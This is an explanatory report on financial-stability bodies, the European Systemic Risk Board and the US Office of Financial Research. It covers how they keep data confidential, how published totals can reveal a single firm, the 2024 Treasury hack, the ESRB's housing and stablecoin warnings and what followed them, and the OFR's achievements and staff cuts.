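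At least twice a year, the ESRB's chair must hold confidential talks with the chair and vice-chairs of the European Parliament's economic committee. An agreement between the two institutions governs these meetings. The ESRB must also answer questions from Parliament, which has to keep any confidential information in the answers secret. A few senior members of Parliament can therefore learn more than the ESRB publishes, but they cannot repeat it in a public debate. Sections 151 to 154 of the Dodd-Frank Act create no such private channel between the OFR and Congress.

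### How a total can give a firm away

A published total can reveal what a single firm did. Suppose an office publishes this table of dealers' repo lending, with invented figures:

| Collateral | Number of dealers | Amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | 8 | $400 billion |
| Corporate bonds | 2 | $30 billion |
| Asset-backed securities | 4 | $50 billion |
| Total | | $480 billion |

Only two dealers lend against corporate bonds, and each probably knows who the other is. The first dealer lent $12 billion. It subtracts this from the $30 billion total and learns that its rival lent exactly $18 billion.

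If the office left only the corporate bond figure blank, anyone could recover it by subtracting the other figures from the total ($480 billion − $400 billion − $50 billion = $30 billion). It therefore has to blank a second figure. If it also removes the figure for asset-backed securities, readers can work out only the sum of the two, $80 billion.

Combining the two rows into one called "other collateral" gives the same protection. If the new row covers six different dealers, the first dealer can work out only that the other five lent a total of $68 billion.

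The office has to check each dealer's share of the total as well as the number of dealers. If one of the six had lent $76 billion of the $80 billion, the total would be a close estimate of that dealer's lending. Readers could also compare tables over time. If the total fell from $80 billion to $62 billion just after one dealer closed its business, they could guess that it had lent about $18 billion.

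Neither the Dodd-Frank Act nor Regulation 1092/2010 sets a minimum number of firms or a maximum share. The EU rule requires only that nobody can identify an institution, and the first table would probably not meet that requirement.

Hiding figures can keep the public from learning about the markets it might most want to know about, such as one with only two lenders. If either stopped lending, borrowers would have only one left. The Bank of England compromised in its 2023 exercise by publishing the combined share of the five banks that would buy the most corporate bonds, which showed how concentrated the market was without revealing any one bank's share.

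### Access for researchers

Since November 2025 the ESRB has been able to let researchers, financial firms and others with a legitimate interest reuse its data for research and innovation. The European Union's main reasons, given in the amending regulation, were that more data would help research on the financial sector and that companies could use the data to test products and business models.

The ESRB can give access to the data only if it makes them anonymous and protects trade secrets and other confidential information. If another authority supplied the data, the ESRB also needs the consent of the authority that first obtained them. Most of the ESRB's data come from other authorities, so it will usually need this consent. The ESRB can still refuse access if that authority consents.

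The anonymous data must not identify member states either. A researcher could study how falling office prices affect banks in general, but could not compare Irish banks with Spanish ones or find out whether one country's supervisor had let its banks take unusual risks. The consent rule also lets a supervisor refuse to release data that might embarrass it.

Records of individual trades are also harder to make anonymous than totals. Even if a code replaces a bank's name, someone who remembers a $5 billion loan from that day can still identify the bank. Removing the amount and the date would prevent this, but would also remove much of what researchers need.

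The OFR can instead bring researchers inside, because the Dodd-Frank Act lets it offer academics and professionals fellowships of up to two years. A fellow may be able to work with data that the OFR could never publish. But the OFR chooses its fellows, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, which is awkward for anyone who wants to test the OFR's own findings.

### The Treasury breach of December 2024

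At the end of December 2024 the Treasury told lawmakers that hackers had got into its workstations and taken unclassified documents. They got in through BeyondTrust, an outside software supplier. Reuters' *Chinese hack of US Treasury breached sanctions office, Washington Post says* (2025) relayed a report, citing unnamed US officials, that the hackers had compromised two offices, the OFR and the one that administers economic sanctions.

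The Treasury did not disclose how many workstations the hackers had reached or what kind of documents they might have obtained, according to OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). The Treasury said it had no evidence that the hackers still had access, and that it had greatly strengthened its defences over the previous four years.

It is therefore unclear whether any firm's trading data were among the documents. Unclassified documents could still include such data, because business data can be highly confidential without being classified. The timing was bad for the OFR, which had started to receive daily reports on bilateral repo that same month. Fortune (2025) reported that the hackers seemed to have taken whatever they found on the hard drives of the machines they reached. If so, the danger to firms depended partly on what OFR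 staff had saved on their computers, however secure the main database was.

Nazareth and Tahyar warned of hacks and leaks in 2011. They also mentioned that WikiLeaks had reportedly obtained confidential files from a large American bank and details of more than 2,000 clients of Bank Julius Baer. So keeping data out of government hands would not make them safe. But the OFR is a more valuable target than a single bank because it holds records from many firms.

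### The weakest agency

The security of the OFR's data depends on every agency that holds a copy. All FSOC members signed an agreement on confidential data that took effect in April 2011 and relied on each agency's own controls. In 2012 CIGFO, a council of inspectors general that oversees FSOC, published its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Controls over Non-public Information*. The audit found that agencies marked and handled such information differently, so a receiving agency might protect a document less carefully than the sender had.

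The auditors compared the agencies' rules but did not test whether the controls worked. FSOC had shared little confidential data by then, and the auditors made no formal recommendations, but they urged FSOC to plan for sharing data quickly and safely in a crisis. They also urged it to prepare for information so sensitive that its release could be catastrophic. The Treasury replied for FSOC that the agencies would review how to protect such data if any arose. CIGFO repeated that it would be better to prepare in advance.

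More recent audits by an inspector general found that the information security programmes of two FSOC members, the Federal Reserve Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were no longer effective, according to National Mortgage News' *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*. The bureau's rating fell from level 4 in the 2024 financial year to level 2 in 2025. American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective:' OIG says* reported that the bureau used outdated software and had no strategy for managing cybersecurity risks. The bureau's chief information officer maintained that its defences were "robust".

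These findings make it harder to rely on the rule that an agency must protect shared data at least as well as the OFR does, because someone has to check that the agency complies. They do not show that anyone exposed OFR data. Such checks can lapse. FedScoop reported that another Treasury office, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, let a bank regulator use its bulk data for more than ten years without a written agreement.

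Agencies can reduce the number of copies by analysing data in one shared place. The OFR has been building a Joint Analysis Data Environment, and CIGFO (2024) listed its development among the subjects that inspectors general had followed over the previous year. With a shared system, agencies could avoid sending files to one another, but a break-in could expose more data at once.

### Fears of financial surveillance

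Some critics feared that the OFR would watch people as well as markets. In May 2010, before the Dodd-Frank Act became law, Jim Harper raised this concern in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, "Planned Economy, Privacy Problems", which Nazareth and Tahyar cited.

The Act's wording gives this fear some basis. Its broad definition of a "financial contract" seems to cover mortgages, and position data include the names of the other parties to a contract. On that reading, the OFR could ask a bank for a list of its mortgage borrowers if the OFR could show that the list would help assess a threat to financial stability.

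The repo rules of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) are much less intrusive. They cover a market used by dealers, banks and funds, not households, and the public can comment on a proposed rule before a standing collection begins. The OFR also has a privacy programme for personal data. The Privacy Act requires agencies to announce new systems of records about individuals, and it gives people rights to see records about themselves and ask for corrections.

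These safeguards would make it hard to build a database of borrowers in secret, but they might not stop the OFR from building one openly. So for now, the strongest protection is that the OFR has asked for records of wholesale lending instead.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also makes the OFR's and the ESRB's research harder to check. Nobody outside government could use the loan records to recalculate the OFR's figures on zero-haircut repo. FSOC's member agencies can obtain the data and repeat the work, but the findings may affect their own policies.

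Outsiders can still examine the methods by reading the published descriptions. They could spot the flaw in the OFR's comparison of those figures with its 2022 pilot without seeing the trades, but they could not find an error in the records themselves.

Publishing more would help. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Compliance with Its Transparency Policy* recommended that FSOC keep looking for data sets it could make public and give more detail in the minutes of its closed meetings. Some secrecy is harder to avoid. In September 2012, the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency completed an audit of how the agency protected the data it exchanged with FSOC. The public notice of that audit, FHFA OIG's *CliftonLarsonAllen LLP's Audit of FHFA's Controls and Protocols* (2012), omits the findings because they could help someone get around the agency's controls.

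## What has the ESRB warned about, and did anyone act?

The ESRB has warned mainly about housing. By July 2025 it had issued 18 warnings and eight recommendations on residential property in individual countries, and in 2022 it issued a general warning about the EU financial system. Most of the countries it warned took some action, but several did less than the ESRB wanted, and at least one had already planned a step the ESRB asked for. The European Commission has been less responsive. By the end of 2024 it had not acted on a 2021 recommendation about money market funds, and in 2025 it openly disagreed with the ESRB about stablecoins.

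### Votes, notice and replies

The General Board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, and the chair decides a tie. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation, or to publish either a warning or a recommendation. Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) sets these thresholds, and Articles 16 to 18 govern the rest of the procedure.

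If all 37 voting members take part, a warning needs 19 votes and a recommendation needs 25. The central bankers have 29 votes, so they could pass either one on their own. At least 25 voting members must attend. If fewer come, the chair can call an extraordinary meeting at which 13 are enough, so seven people could in theory adopt a warning. They could not publish it, because a vote on publication always requires at least 25 members to attend.

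The ESRB addresses its warnings and recommendations to public authorities, such as the EU, member states, supervisors and the ESAs, and never to banks or funds. Before publishing one, it must inform the Council of the EU early enough for the Council to react, though the Council has no veto. It must also tell the addressees, who may publish a reply.

Governments can see ESRB recommendations weeks before the public does. The Council circulated the *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019), on housing in Luxembourg, about two months before the public saw it. It sent national officials the *Draft Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2025), on stablecoins, 17 days before publication. A government can use that time to prepare its defence, or to announce a measure first and appear to have acted unprompted.

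The duty to act or explain applies to recommendations but not to warnings. If the ESRB rejects an addressee's explanation for not following a public recommendation, the European Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision, and the addressee can ask to join the discussion. The procedure then ends without a fine or a court case.

In an emergency, the ESRB can send the Council a confidential warning. The Council then decides whether to declare an emergency, which would give the ESAs extra powers over national supervisors.

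### Three rounds of housing warnings

A fall in house prices can damage an economy even if no bank fails, because households with large mortgages cut their spending. Authorities can respond with borrower-based measures, which limit the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value or the borrower's income. They can also make banks hold more capital against mortgage losses, which protects the banks but not the borrowers.

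| Year of publication | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom | None |
| 2019 | The Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden |
| 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

In 2016 the ESRB was worried about high household debt, fast growth in mortgage lending, loose lending standards and, in some countries, overvalued homes. When it followed up, the ESRB (2019) found that most of the eight countries had introduced both bank capital measures and limits on borrowing. Belgium, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg had relied on bank capital measures. Luxembourg's authorities had no legal power to limit borrowing.

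The results were mixed. Danish household debt had fallen by at least 16 percentage points, to about 230 percent of income, but was still among the highest in Europe. Dutch household debt had fallen from 219 to 209 percent of income, but buyers could still borrow the full value of a home, and annual growth in real house prices had risen from 4.5 to 7.3 percent. In Belgium household debt had risen, and more than a third of new mortgages exceeded 90 percent of the home's value. In Finland some of the borrowing had moved to housing companies, whose household shareholders in practice repay the loans.

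The ESRB thought some countries had set their limits too loosely. A limit can also become looser without anybody changing it. If a country caps mortgages at 90 percent of a home's value, the buyer of a €300,000 home can borrow €270,000. If the price rises to €360,000, the buyer can borrow €324,000, even if their income hasn't risen. The authorities that set these limits had no control over other causes, such as tax rules and a shortage of homes.

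In September 2019 the ESRB (2019) concluded that only two of the eight countries it had warned, Austria and the United Kingdom, were doing enough. It sent recommendations to the responsible ministers of the other six, with deadlines from 2020 to 2022. It also warned five more countries and expected them to report back within a year, although the regulation does not require an answer to a warning. Two out of eight is a poor result for warnings alone, but the three years since the warnings were a short time to reduce debts that people repay over decades.

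The recommendations did not bring quick results either. Unassuming Economist (2022), a blog that reproduced the ESRB's next assessment, listed Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden as still highly vulnerable. Belgium and Finland had medium vulnerability, as did four of the five countries that had received warnings in 2019. The fifth, Norway, was still highly vulnerable. The ESRB issued new recommendations to Germany, which had previously received a warning, and to Austria, whose policy it had judged sufficient less than three years earlier.

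The ESRB graded the response to its 2019 recommendations in stages. It published a first summary in March 2021, and its *Compliance report* (2023) covers each of the six countries. The grading criteria are set out in *Implementation standards for country-specific Recommendations* (2022). To be "fully compliant" with the first part of its recommendation, Belgium needed legally binding limits on borrowing in force, so guidance to banks would not have been enough. The assessors also considered whether the measures were proportionate and whether Belgium had reported properly. The grades depended on what a government did, so a country could earn the best one even if its households went deeper into debt.

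Austria shows how effective an ESRB recommendation can be and how long the effect may last. After the 2016 warning, Austria gave its authorities the power to limit mortgage borrowing, but they issued only non-binding guidance. The ESRB published its recommendation in February 2022, and that June Austria introduced binding limits capping loans at 90 percent of a home's value, repayments at 40 percent of income and terms at 35 years. In July 2025 it made all three limits non-binding again, as the ESRB noted in its annual report.

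Belgium offers better evidence of lasting improvement. It decided that from July 2026 it would no longer apply an extra capital requirement to mortgages, because its authorities judged that the risks had fallen since 2020. They attributed part of the fall to supervisory measures of the kind the ESRB had been urging. But they also raised a broader capital requirement to cover the remaining risk from mortgages.

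According to PwC's *ESRB publishes follow-up report on residential real estate sector vulnerabilities*, a later ESRB review found that accumulated residential real estate vulnerabilities were still significant in most countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In July 2025 Tuomas Peltonen, the deputy head of the ESRB's secretariat, asked members of the European Parliament to put borrower-based measures into EU law. That would give every country these legal tools, which nearly a decade of warnings and recommendations had not done.

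### The general warning of September 2022

On 22 September 2022 the ESRB adopted its first general warning, covering the whole EU financial system. Russia had invaded Ukraine, energy prices had soared, and central banks were raising interest rates while growth slowed. The ESRB warned that households and companies might struggle to repay their debts, that asset prices might fall sharply, and that banks' loans might lose quality as a result. It urged banks to set aside enough for bad loans, and asked authorities to preserve or build up capital buffers and to deal with risks outside banking.

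These dangers were already widely known by then. The warning was useful mainly because the ESRB used it to tell dozens of authorities at once that the danger was severe enough to prepare for.

Because a warning requires no reply, the ESRB did not grade responses to this one. The best available measure of what followed is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that authorities require banks to build up and can release in a downturn. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, the capital euro area banks held for this buffer grew by €82.4 billion. According to an earlier ESRB annual report, the increase had reached €76.4 billion by the third quarter of 2024, so nearly all of it came within two years of the warning.

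The warning was probably not the only reason for these increases. Authorities often give banks about a year's notice of an increase, so some of the capital added in the first year probably came from decisions made before September 2022. Many authorities had also changed their general approach. By March 2026, 17 countries had decided to aim for a buffer above zero even when risks are ordinary, so that they could release it after an unexpected shock. Greece, Poland, Portugal and Spain first announced such a buffer in the year to March 2025, which was late for a response to an urgent warning.

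Banks are also less well protected than the €82.4 billion suggests. The ESRB's annual report for 2025 explains that another requirement, the systemic risk buffer, has fallen by a similar amount since the pandemic. Authorities have therefore partly replaced the systemic risk buffer with the countercyclical buffer, which is at least easier to release in a crisis.

European banks were still profitable and well capitalised in 2025. This could be because the ESRB's warning worked, but it could equally be because the recession never became as bad as the ESRB feared.

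### Stablecoins issued on both sides of a border

On 25 September 2025 the ESRB made a recommendation, which the Commission did not want, about stablecoins issued jointly by a company in the EU and one outside it, often in the same corporate group. The tokens are identical, but each company holds part of the reserves that back them, under its own country's laws.

Suppose a group has issued 100 million tokens worth one dollar each, 90 million from its American company and 10 million from its European one, and has divided the reserves in the same proportion. If holders lose confidence, many will want their money back at once. The European company must pay them in full without a fee, so if the American company charges a fee or delays payment, holders of American tokens have a reason to redeem them in Europe. Once holders have redeemed 10 million tokens there, the European reserve is empty. European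 holders then depend on money from the United States, whose authorities might stop it from leaving the country.

The ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 September 2025* (2025) notes that Circle's USDC, a large stablecoin, lost its fixed value in March 2023 when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Because stablecoin issuers keep deposits at a small number of banks, a run on a stablecoin could also spread to those banks. By September 2025, two companies already had permission in the EU for joint schemes.

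The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) allows several companies in the EU to issue the same token together. It does not mention partners outside the EU, and national supervisors disagreed about whether such partners were allowed. The disagreement affected the whole EU, because a company with permission from one EU country can operate in all of them. The French supervisor had asked the EU authorities for an answer in 2024, according to Reed Smith's *EU third country stablecoin multi issuance schemes under MiCAR*.

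The ESRB made ten recommendations:

- The Commission should treat joint schemes with outside companies as not permitted, and report on this by 31 December 2025.
- If it would not do so, the Commission and supervisors should introduce safeguards. The Commission should, for example, check whether other countries' rules are as strict as the EU's, and supervisors should demand data on where the tokens and reserves are. Seven of these recommendations have a deadline of 31 December 2026.
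- The EBA should update its guidance on these issuers, and ESMA should make national supervision of crypto companies more consistent, both by 31 December 2027.

The Commission did not share the ESRB's alarm. Its spokesperson told Reuters that MiCA "provides a robust and proportionate framework", according to CryptoRank's *EU Commission rejects ECB alarm, says current stablecoin rules are sufficient*. Six crypto industry groups, one of which had Circle as a member, had just asked the Commission to confirm that joint issuance was legal. Cointelegraph's *Brussels’ softer tone on foreign stablecoins sparks industry optimism* reports the Commission's argument that a run was highly unlikely, and that foreign holders would mostly redeem their tokens in places like the United States, where most of the tokens and reserves are.

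This account is reasonable if the American company keeps paying promptly during a run, but the ESRB was worried about a run in which it does not. In the example above, redeeming just one in nine of the American tokens in Europe would empty the European reserve, so "mostly" is not very reassuring. The Commission could fairly answer that a ban has drawbacks too. As Ledger Insights' *EU Systemic Risk Board recommends banning multi issuance stablecoins* observed, a ban would probably push Europeans towards foreign stablecoins, which EU supervisors control even less.

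The same article cited a Bloomberg report that the ECB had proposed the measure and other ESRB members had backed it. The ECB had already made its case in a paper that the Council of the EU published. ECRI's *Stablecoins and MiCA* (2025) described an institutional dispute in which leading members of the European Parliament sided with the ECB, while the Commission tried to settle the question through internal procedures. The ESRB's recommendation therefore gave the ECB's position wider backing and a deadline, and obliged the Commission to answer in writing.

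The deadline for the ban passed with the matter unresolved. On 20 May 2026 the Commission opened two public consultations on MiCA, which featured joint issuance prominently, according to Ledger Insights' *EU Commission opens MiCA review, takes aim at multi-jurisdiction stablecoins*. The consultations closed at the end of August. In September the central banks were still asking for new powers to restrict tokens tied to the dollar and other foreign currencies, according to Euronews' *ECB calls for tougher EU crypto rules and curbs on dollar stablecoins* (2026).

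The consultations are some evidence that the Commission takes the issue seriously, but they only weakly suggest that the ESRB caused it to act, because MiCA already required a review. That review includes a report, due by June 2027, on whether the EU needs a way to judge other countries' rules. PwC Legal's *Scope, stablecoins, CASPs and more* (2026) links the consultations to the review, which the ESRB had specifically advised against waiting for.

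In early December 2026, most of the safeguards were not yet due. The ESRB had also left stablecoins off its list of four recommendations to assess during 2026, so it had not graded the Commission. Supervisors can follow some of the advice without the Commission, because they can already require a European issuer to report how many tokens are in circulation inside and outside the EU, who holds them and where the reserves are.

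### What a good grade is worth

The ESRB grades compliance with each recommendation separately, and the grades are usually high. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it completed three assessments covering two recommendations, and most addressees were "fully compliant" or "largely compliant". JD Supra reported that every authority fell into one of these two groups in an earlier assessment on the countercyclical buffer. Frank Dierick, in an article for the Belgian Financial Forum, attributed the "very high compliance rate" to the ESRB's membership, the threat of publicity, and the duty to act or explain.

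The assessors are not independent of those they grade. Experts from the ESRB's member institutions make up each assessment team, and the General Board approves the result. A central bank can therefore vote for a recommendation, carry it out, and have colleagues from other central banks judge how well it did. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (2021), filed a report on the country's response to the 2019 housing recommendation.

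The grades can also be generous. "Inaction sufficiently explained" is a respectable grade, and many authorities received it in the recent assessment on sharing information about foreign bank branches. Doing nothing may well be right for a country with few such branches, but when inaction counts as compliance, a high compliance rate is weak evidence of change. Similarly, the Commission received the top grade on property data before it had proposed the law the ESRB had asked for.

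Some recipients of ESRB requests would have acted anyway. In 2019 the ESRB asked Luxembourg for a law that would allow limits on mortgage borrowing. According to Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, the government had already proposed one, but parliament had not yet passed it. The ESRB may still have helped to speed up the law.

Because governors sit on the board, those who vote for a recommendation will find it awkward to ignore it at home, which gives the ESRB more influence. But governors may vote only for things they already intend to do, and the two-thirds rule makes it hard to adopt anything that many of them dislike. Readers therefore can't tell from a compliance grade whether a recommendation changed what a country did.

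Responses are more revealing when the addressee disagreed or had to do something difficult. The Commission has one vote on the General Board, so the other members can outvote it. In 2021 the ESRB recommended that the Commission reform money market funds, partly by requiring more of them to let their share price move with the value of their assets. A fixed price gives investors a reason to withdraw before the fund admits a loss, as they did from the Reserve Fund in 2008. ESMA made similar proposals. By December 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom were dealing with the problem, but the ESRB noted that the EU had taken no action.

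That comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. A central bank can often raise a capital buffer on its own, while the Commission can only propose a law, which Parliament and the Council must then pass. The housing recommendations were also hard to carry out, because they went to ministers and some of the remedies involved taxes and construction. Still, the ESRB's record is clearly better when the recipient agrees with it and can act alone.

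### A favourable review by insiders

Critics of soft law (advice and rules without binding force) say people follow it only when doing so is easy. The money market fund case fits that criticism well. The stablecoin case fits it less well because the Commission disputed the danger itself.

Binding powers would create a different problem, because the unelected central bankers who dominate the General Board could then tell a finance minister how to tax homes or how much a family may borrow. De Larosière and colleagues proposed a middle course, referring inadequate responses to senior finance officials, but it never became law, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

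A High-Level Group on the ESRB Review took a more favourable view of soft powers. In its December 2024 report, *Building on a Decade of Success*, it judged that the ESRB was "successfully fulfilling its mandate" through its broad membership and effective use of those powers. The group's four members were Olli Rehn, governor of Finland's central bank and first vice-chair of the ESRB; Luis de Guindos, Vice-President of the ECB; and Stephen Cecchetti and Pablo Hernández de Cos, who held senior posts on the ESRB's advisory committees (ESRB, 2024). They studied ten years of the ESRB's work and surveyed one of those committees.

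All four therefore belonged to the body they were judging. They knew its work and were well placed to suggest improvements, but their praise is weak evidence of its influence. An outside review would have had to ask authorities what they did differently because of the ESRB. The regulation also required the Commission to report by the end of 2024 on whether the ESRB's mission or organisation needed a review, including possible alternatives to the present model.

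The group made eight recommendations, and the General Board agreed in June 2025 on how to carry them out. It gave priority to a stress test of the whole EU financial system, built on an existing ECB model, and to a framework for judging whether each country's policy matches its risks. It also wanted to look at activities such as lending and asset management across all the firms that do them, not just banks. The work had begun by March 2026. These changes should improve the ESRB's analysis, but they do not increase the pressure on anyone to follow its advice.

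The group also thought the ESRB had too many minor duties. EU laws had given it around 90 tasks beyond those in its own regulation. The ESRB scored each from 1 to 4 for its importance to the whole system and proposed to drop or reduce its part in about 30 of them, such as advising on capital rules for environmentally friendly lending. It expected this to free about two full-time posts, but it has to keep performing all 30 tasks until the Commission and EU lawmakers agree to change the laws.

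## What has the OFR achieved, and why could it be cut so deeply?

The OFR's most distinctive achievement is its data on bilateral repo, which no other agency collects. It also helped establish a worldwide code for identifying companies, and it publishes risk indicators and research that resemble the work of other bodies. FSOC, the council it serves, has seldom acted on warnings about systemic risk. The Treasury could shrink the office because the Dodd-Frank Act let the President and the Treasury Secretary decide its leadership and size, even though the Act kept its budget outside Congress's control.

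### A code for every company

The legal entity identifier (LEI), which firms use in their repo reports, is a code of 20 letters and digits. Every subsidiary in a group has its own, so a bank working out its exposure to the whole group also needs a record of which company owns which.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the OFR led the adoption of the code in the United States. Companies get their codes from private organisations, not from the OFR. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, which the Office of Financial Research (2025) describes as a global group of public authorities, oversees the system. In November 2025 the committee's chair was from the OFR.

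The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* reports that 3.08 million codes had been issued worldwide by the end of the 2025 financial year, 56 percent more than four years earlier. The OFR lists this total among its own performance measures, although much of the credit now belongs to the issuers and to regulators who encourage companies to use the codes. It also counts how often regulators write financial data standards into their rules, which happened seven times in 2024 and not at all in 2025. The office attributed the drop to the administration's policy of deregulation.

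If the OFR closed, the committee would need a new chair, but companies could still get their codes. A code is of little use until most firms have one, so the early persuasion was probably the hard part, and the success of that work has made the OFR easier to do without.

### Monitors, a benchmark and some warnings

The OFR publishes monitors, which are web pages with regularly updated data on subjects such as money market funds, hedge funds, short-term lending and the largest banks. In 2025 the office updated 99 percent of its monitors and answered all of FSOC's research requests on time. These figures show that the staff did their work, but not whether any regulator acted differently because of it.

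In November 2025, the Congressional Research Service examined who else could produce the OFR's main outputs. It concluded that anyone could rebuild the monitors that use public data, but only the agencies that collect confidential reports could rebuild the rest. The OFR's research resembles that of universities and the Federal Reserve, which has its own financial stability division. Its annual report contains similar information to FSOC's annual report and the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly one. The main exception was the OFR's collection of bilateral repo data, which another agency would have to take over and might lack the legal authority to continue.

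The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the OFR's data on centrally cleared repo, along with other data, to calculate the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* SOFR measures the cost of borrowing overnight against Treasuries. Lenders use it to set interest rates on many financial products, and it replaced LIBOR, an older benchmark that had lost its credibility. More people probably depend on the OFR's contribution to SOFR than on anything else it does. But the clearing house has the same records, so the New York Fed might be able to get them without the OFR.

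The OFR's defenders also credit it with early warnings about the basis trade, in which hedge funds buy Treasuries with borrowed money and sell futures on them to profit from a small gap between the two prices. Feldberg writes in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that OFR researchers drew attention to the trade long before March 2020, when a rush for cash disrupted the Treasury market. The trade was a real weakness, but the researchers later found that it had not been the biggest contributor to the disruption.

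The annual reports are harder to credit with foresight. On 12 January 2023 the OFR reported that threats to financial stability were higher than a year before. The summary of that report in *Annual Reports* lists inflation, tight credit, geopolitics, cybersecurity, digital assets and climate change. Two months later Silicon Valley Bank failed, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. A supervisor could not have used such a list to work out which banks to examine first.

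The Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that hedge fund borrowing had risen rapidly and that buyers of corporate debt were accepting very little extra interest for the risk. It also says that some dangers had receded. For example, concern about unrealised losses on banks' securities had faded.

### The 2013 study of asset managers

In September 2013 the OFR published a study of asset managers, companies that invest other people's money. FSOC had asked for it while considering whether any of them needed stricter supervision. The OFR warned that managers who crowd into the same investments, or whose clients all withdraw at once, may have to sell quickly and push prices down for everyone else.

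The industry objected that asset managers invest their clients' money, so the clients bear the losses and a manager's failure need not hurt anyone else. The objection has some legal weight, because the Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to consider how far a company manages assets rather than owning them. But it does not fully address the OFR's concern about forced sales, which can happen without any manager failing.

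The SEC, which regulates asset managers, took the unusual step of inviting public comments on the OFR's study. In December 2014 FSOC also asked for comments, on the industry's products and activities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the idea of designating asset managers never got beyond its first stages, reportedly because the industry and the SEC opposed it.

Asset managers had good reason to fight the OFR's study. The OFR had no power to regulate them, but FSOC could have used the study to justify stricter supervision. A research office can face the same opposition as a regulator if other bodies may act on its findings.

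### What FSOC did with its own powers

The four nonbank firms that FSOC designated for Federal Reserve supervision left it in different ways.

| Firm | Business | Designated | Released | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
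| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital provides the best evidence that designation can work. Before FSOC released it, the company had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent. Prudential had more assets when FSOC released it than when FSOC designated it. A federal court found MetLife's designation "arbitrary and capricious", and the first Trump administration dropped the government's appeal. The Federal Reserve proposed stricter rules for the four designated firms but never finished them, so none of the firms had to follow them.

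There is no public record of FSOC starting the designation process for another firm since 2014. In 2019 it made designation a last resort and required a cost-benefit analysis first. It dropped both requirements in 2023, and in September 2025 it announced another review. The OFR's role in collecting information for these decisions has therefore been dormant for most of its existence.

FSOC had more success with clearing houses and payment systems. It designated eight of them in 2012, including FICC, the clearing house for repo. All eight remain under stricter risk-management standards. They had less reason to object, because they kept their existing regulators and gained access to Federal Reserve loans.

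FSOC made its one formal recommendation to a regulator in 2012, on money market funds, reportedly at the request of the SEC's own chair. The chair already wanted reform, but most of the SEC's commissioners would not vote for it, so the chair wanted outside pressure. The recommendation helped the chair, and the SEC later adopted new rules.

Nobody seems to have played that part in 2022. A text box on page 38 of FSOC's annual report that year described the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. Regulators took no public action before the following spring, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred, largely because of rising rates.

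The Congressional Research Service suggests that one could see the annual reports as bureaucratic cover in case something goes wrong, because they list every possible threat without setting priorities. It also gives a political reason for the inaction. To prevent a crisis, regulators must usually impose costs on firms while the danger is still abstract. Better research from the OFR might have made the danger more concrete, but regulators would still have had to impose those costs.

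### How the protections failed

The OFR has strong formal protection for an office inside a government department. Its director has a six-year term, longer than a President's, so that the work can continue from one administration to the next. But no director has served all six years. Richard Berner, the first, took office in January 2013 and left at the end of 2017. Dino Falaschetti left in 2022, and the Senate did not confirm Ron Borzekowski, whom President Biden nominated to replace him.

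When the director's post is vacant, an acting director runs the office. Ken Phelan, who took over from Berner, was also the Treasury's chief risk officer at the time. The director's legal discretion offers little independence if the acting director also has a job under the Treasury Secretary.

Legal protection from dismissal for the OFR's director might not have helped. Congress gave that protection to the directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, but the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional in both cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators*. It also would not have stopped a President from leaving the post empty.

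The OFR's money comes from fees on bank holding companies with more than $250 billion in assets, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. The director sets the budget, and the law sets no minimum, so an acting director who agrees with the Treasury Secretary can shrink the office without asking Congress. Funding the OFR through fees may even have made the cuts easier, because no annual spending law specified how much it should get.

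The director must also testify every year before one committee in each house of Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 12 Banks and Banking* bars any other official from requiring the director to submit the testimony for approval or comment beforehand. In *Examining the Office of Financial Research*, Berner (2017) began his last appearance by noting that his views did not necessarily represent the President's.

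This freedom would help a director who wanted to warn Congress about the Treasury, but the Congressional Research Service found only three House hearings and one Senate hearing on the OFR between 2011 and 2024.

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the OFR to exist and to have a data centre and a research centre, but it does not specify how many people should work in them.

### The layoffs of 2018

The first Trump administration tested these protections in 2017. Its May budget proposed cutting up to 84 jobs, about 38 percent of the staff, and a quarter of the OFR's spending. In June, according to American Banker, a Treasury report recommended folding the office into the department and letting the Treasury set the OFR's budget. That change would have required a new law, but the administration could cut jobs without one.

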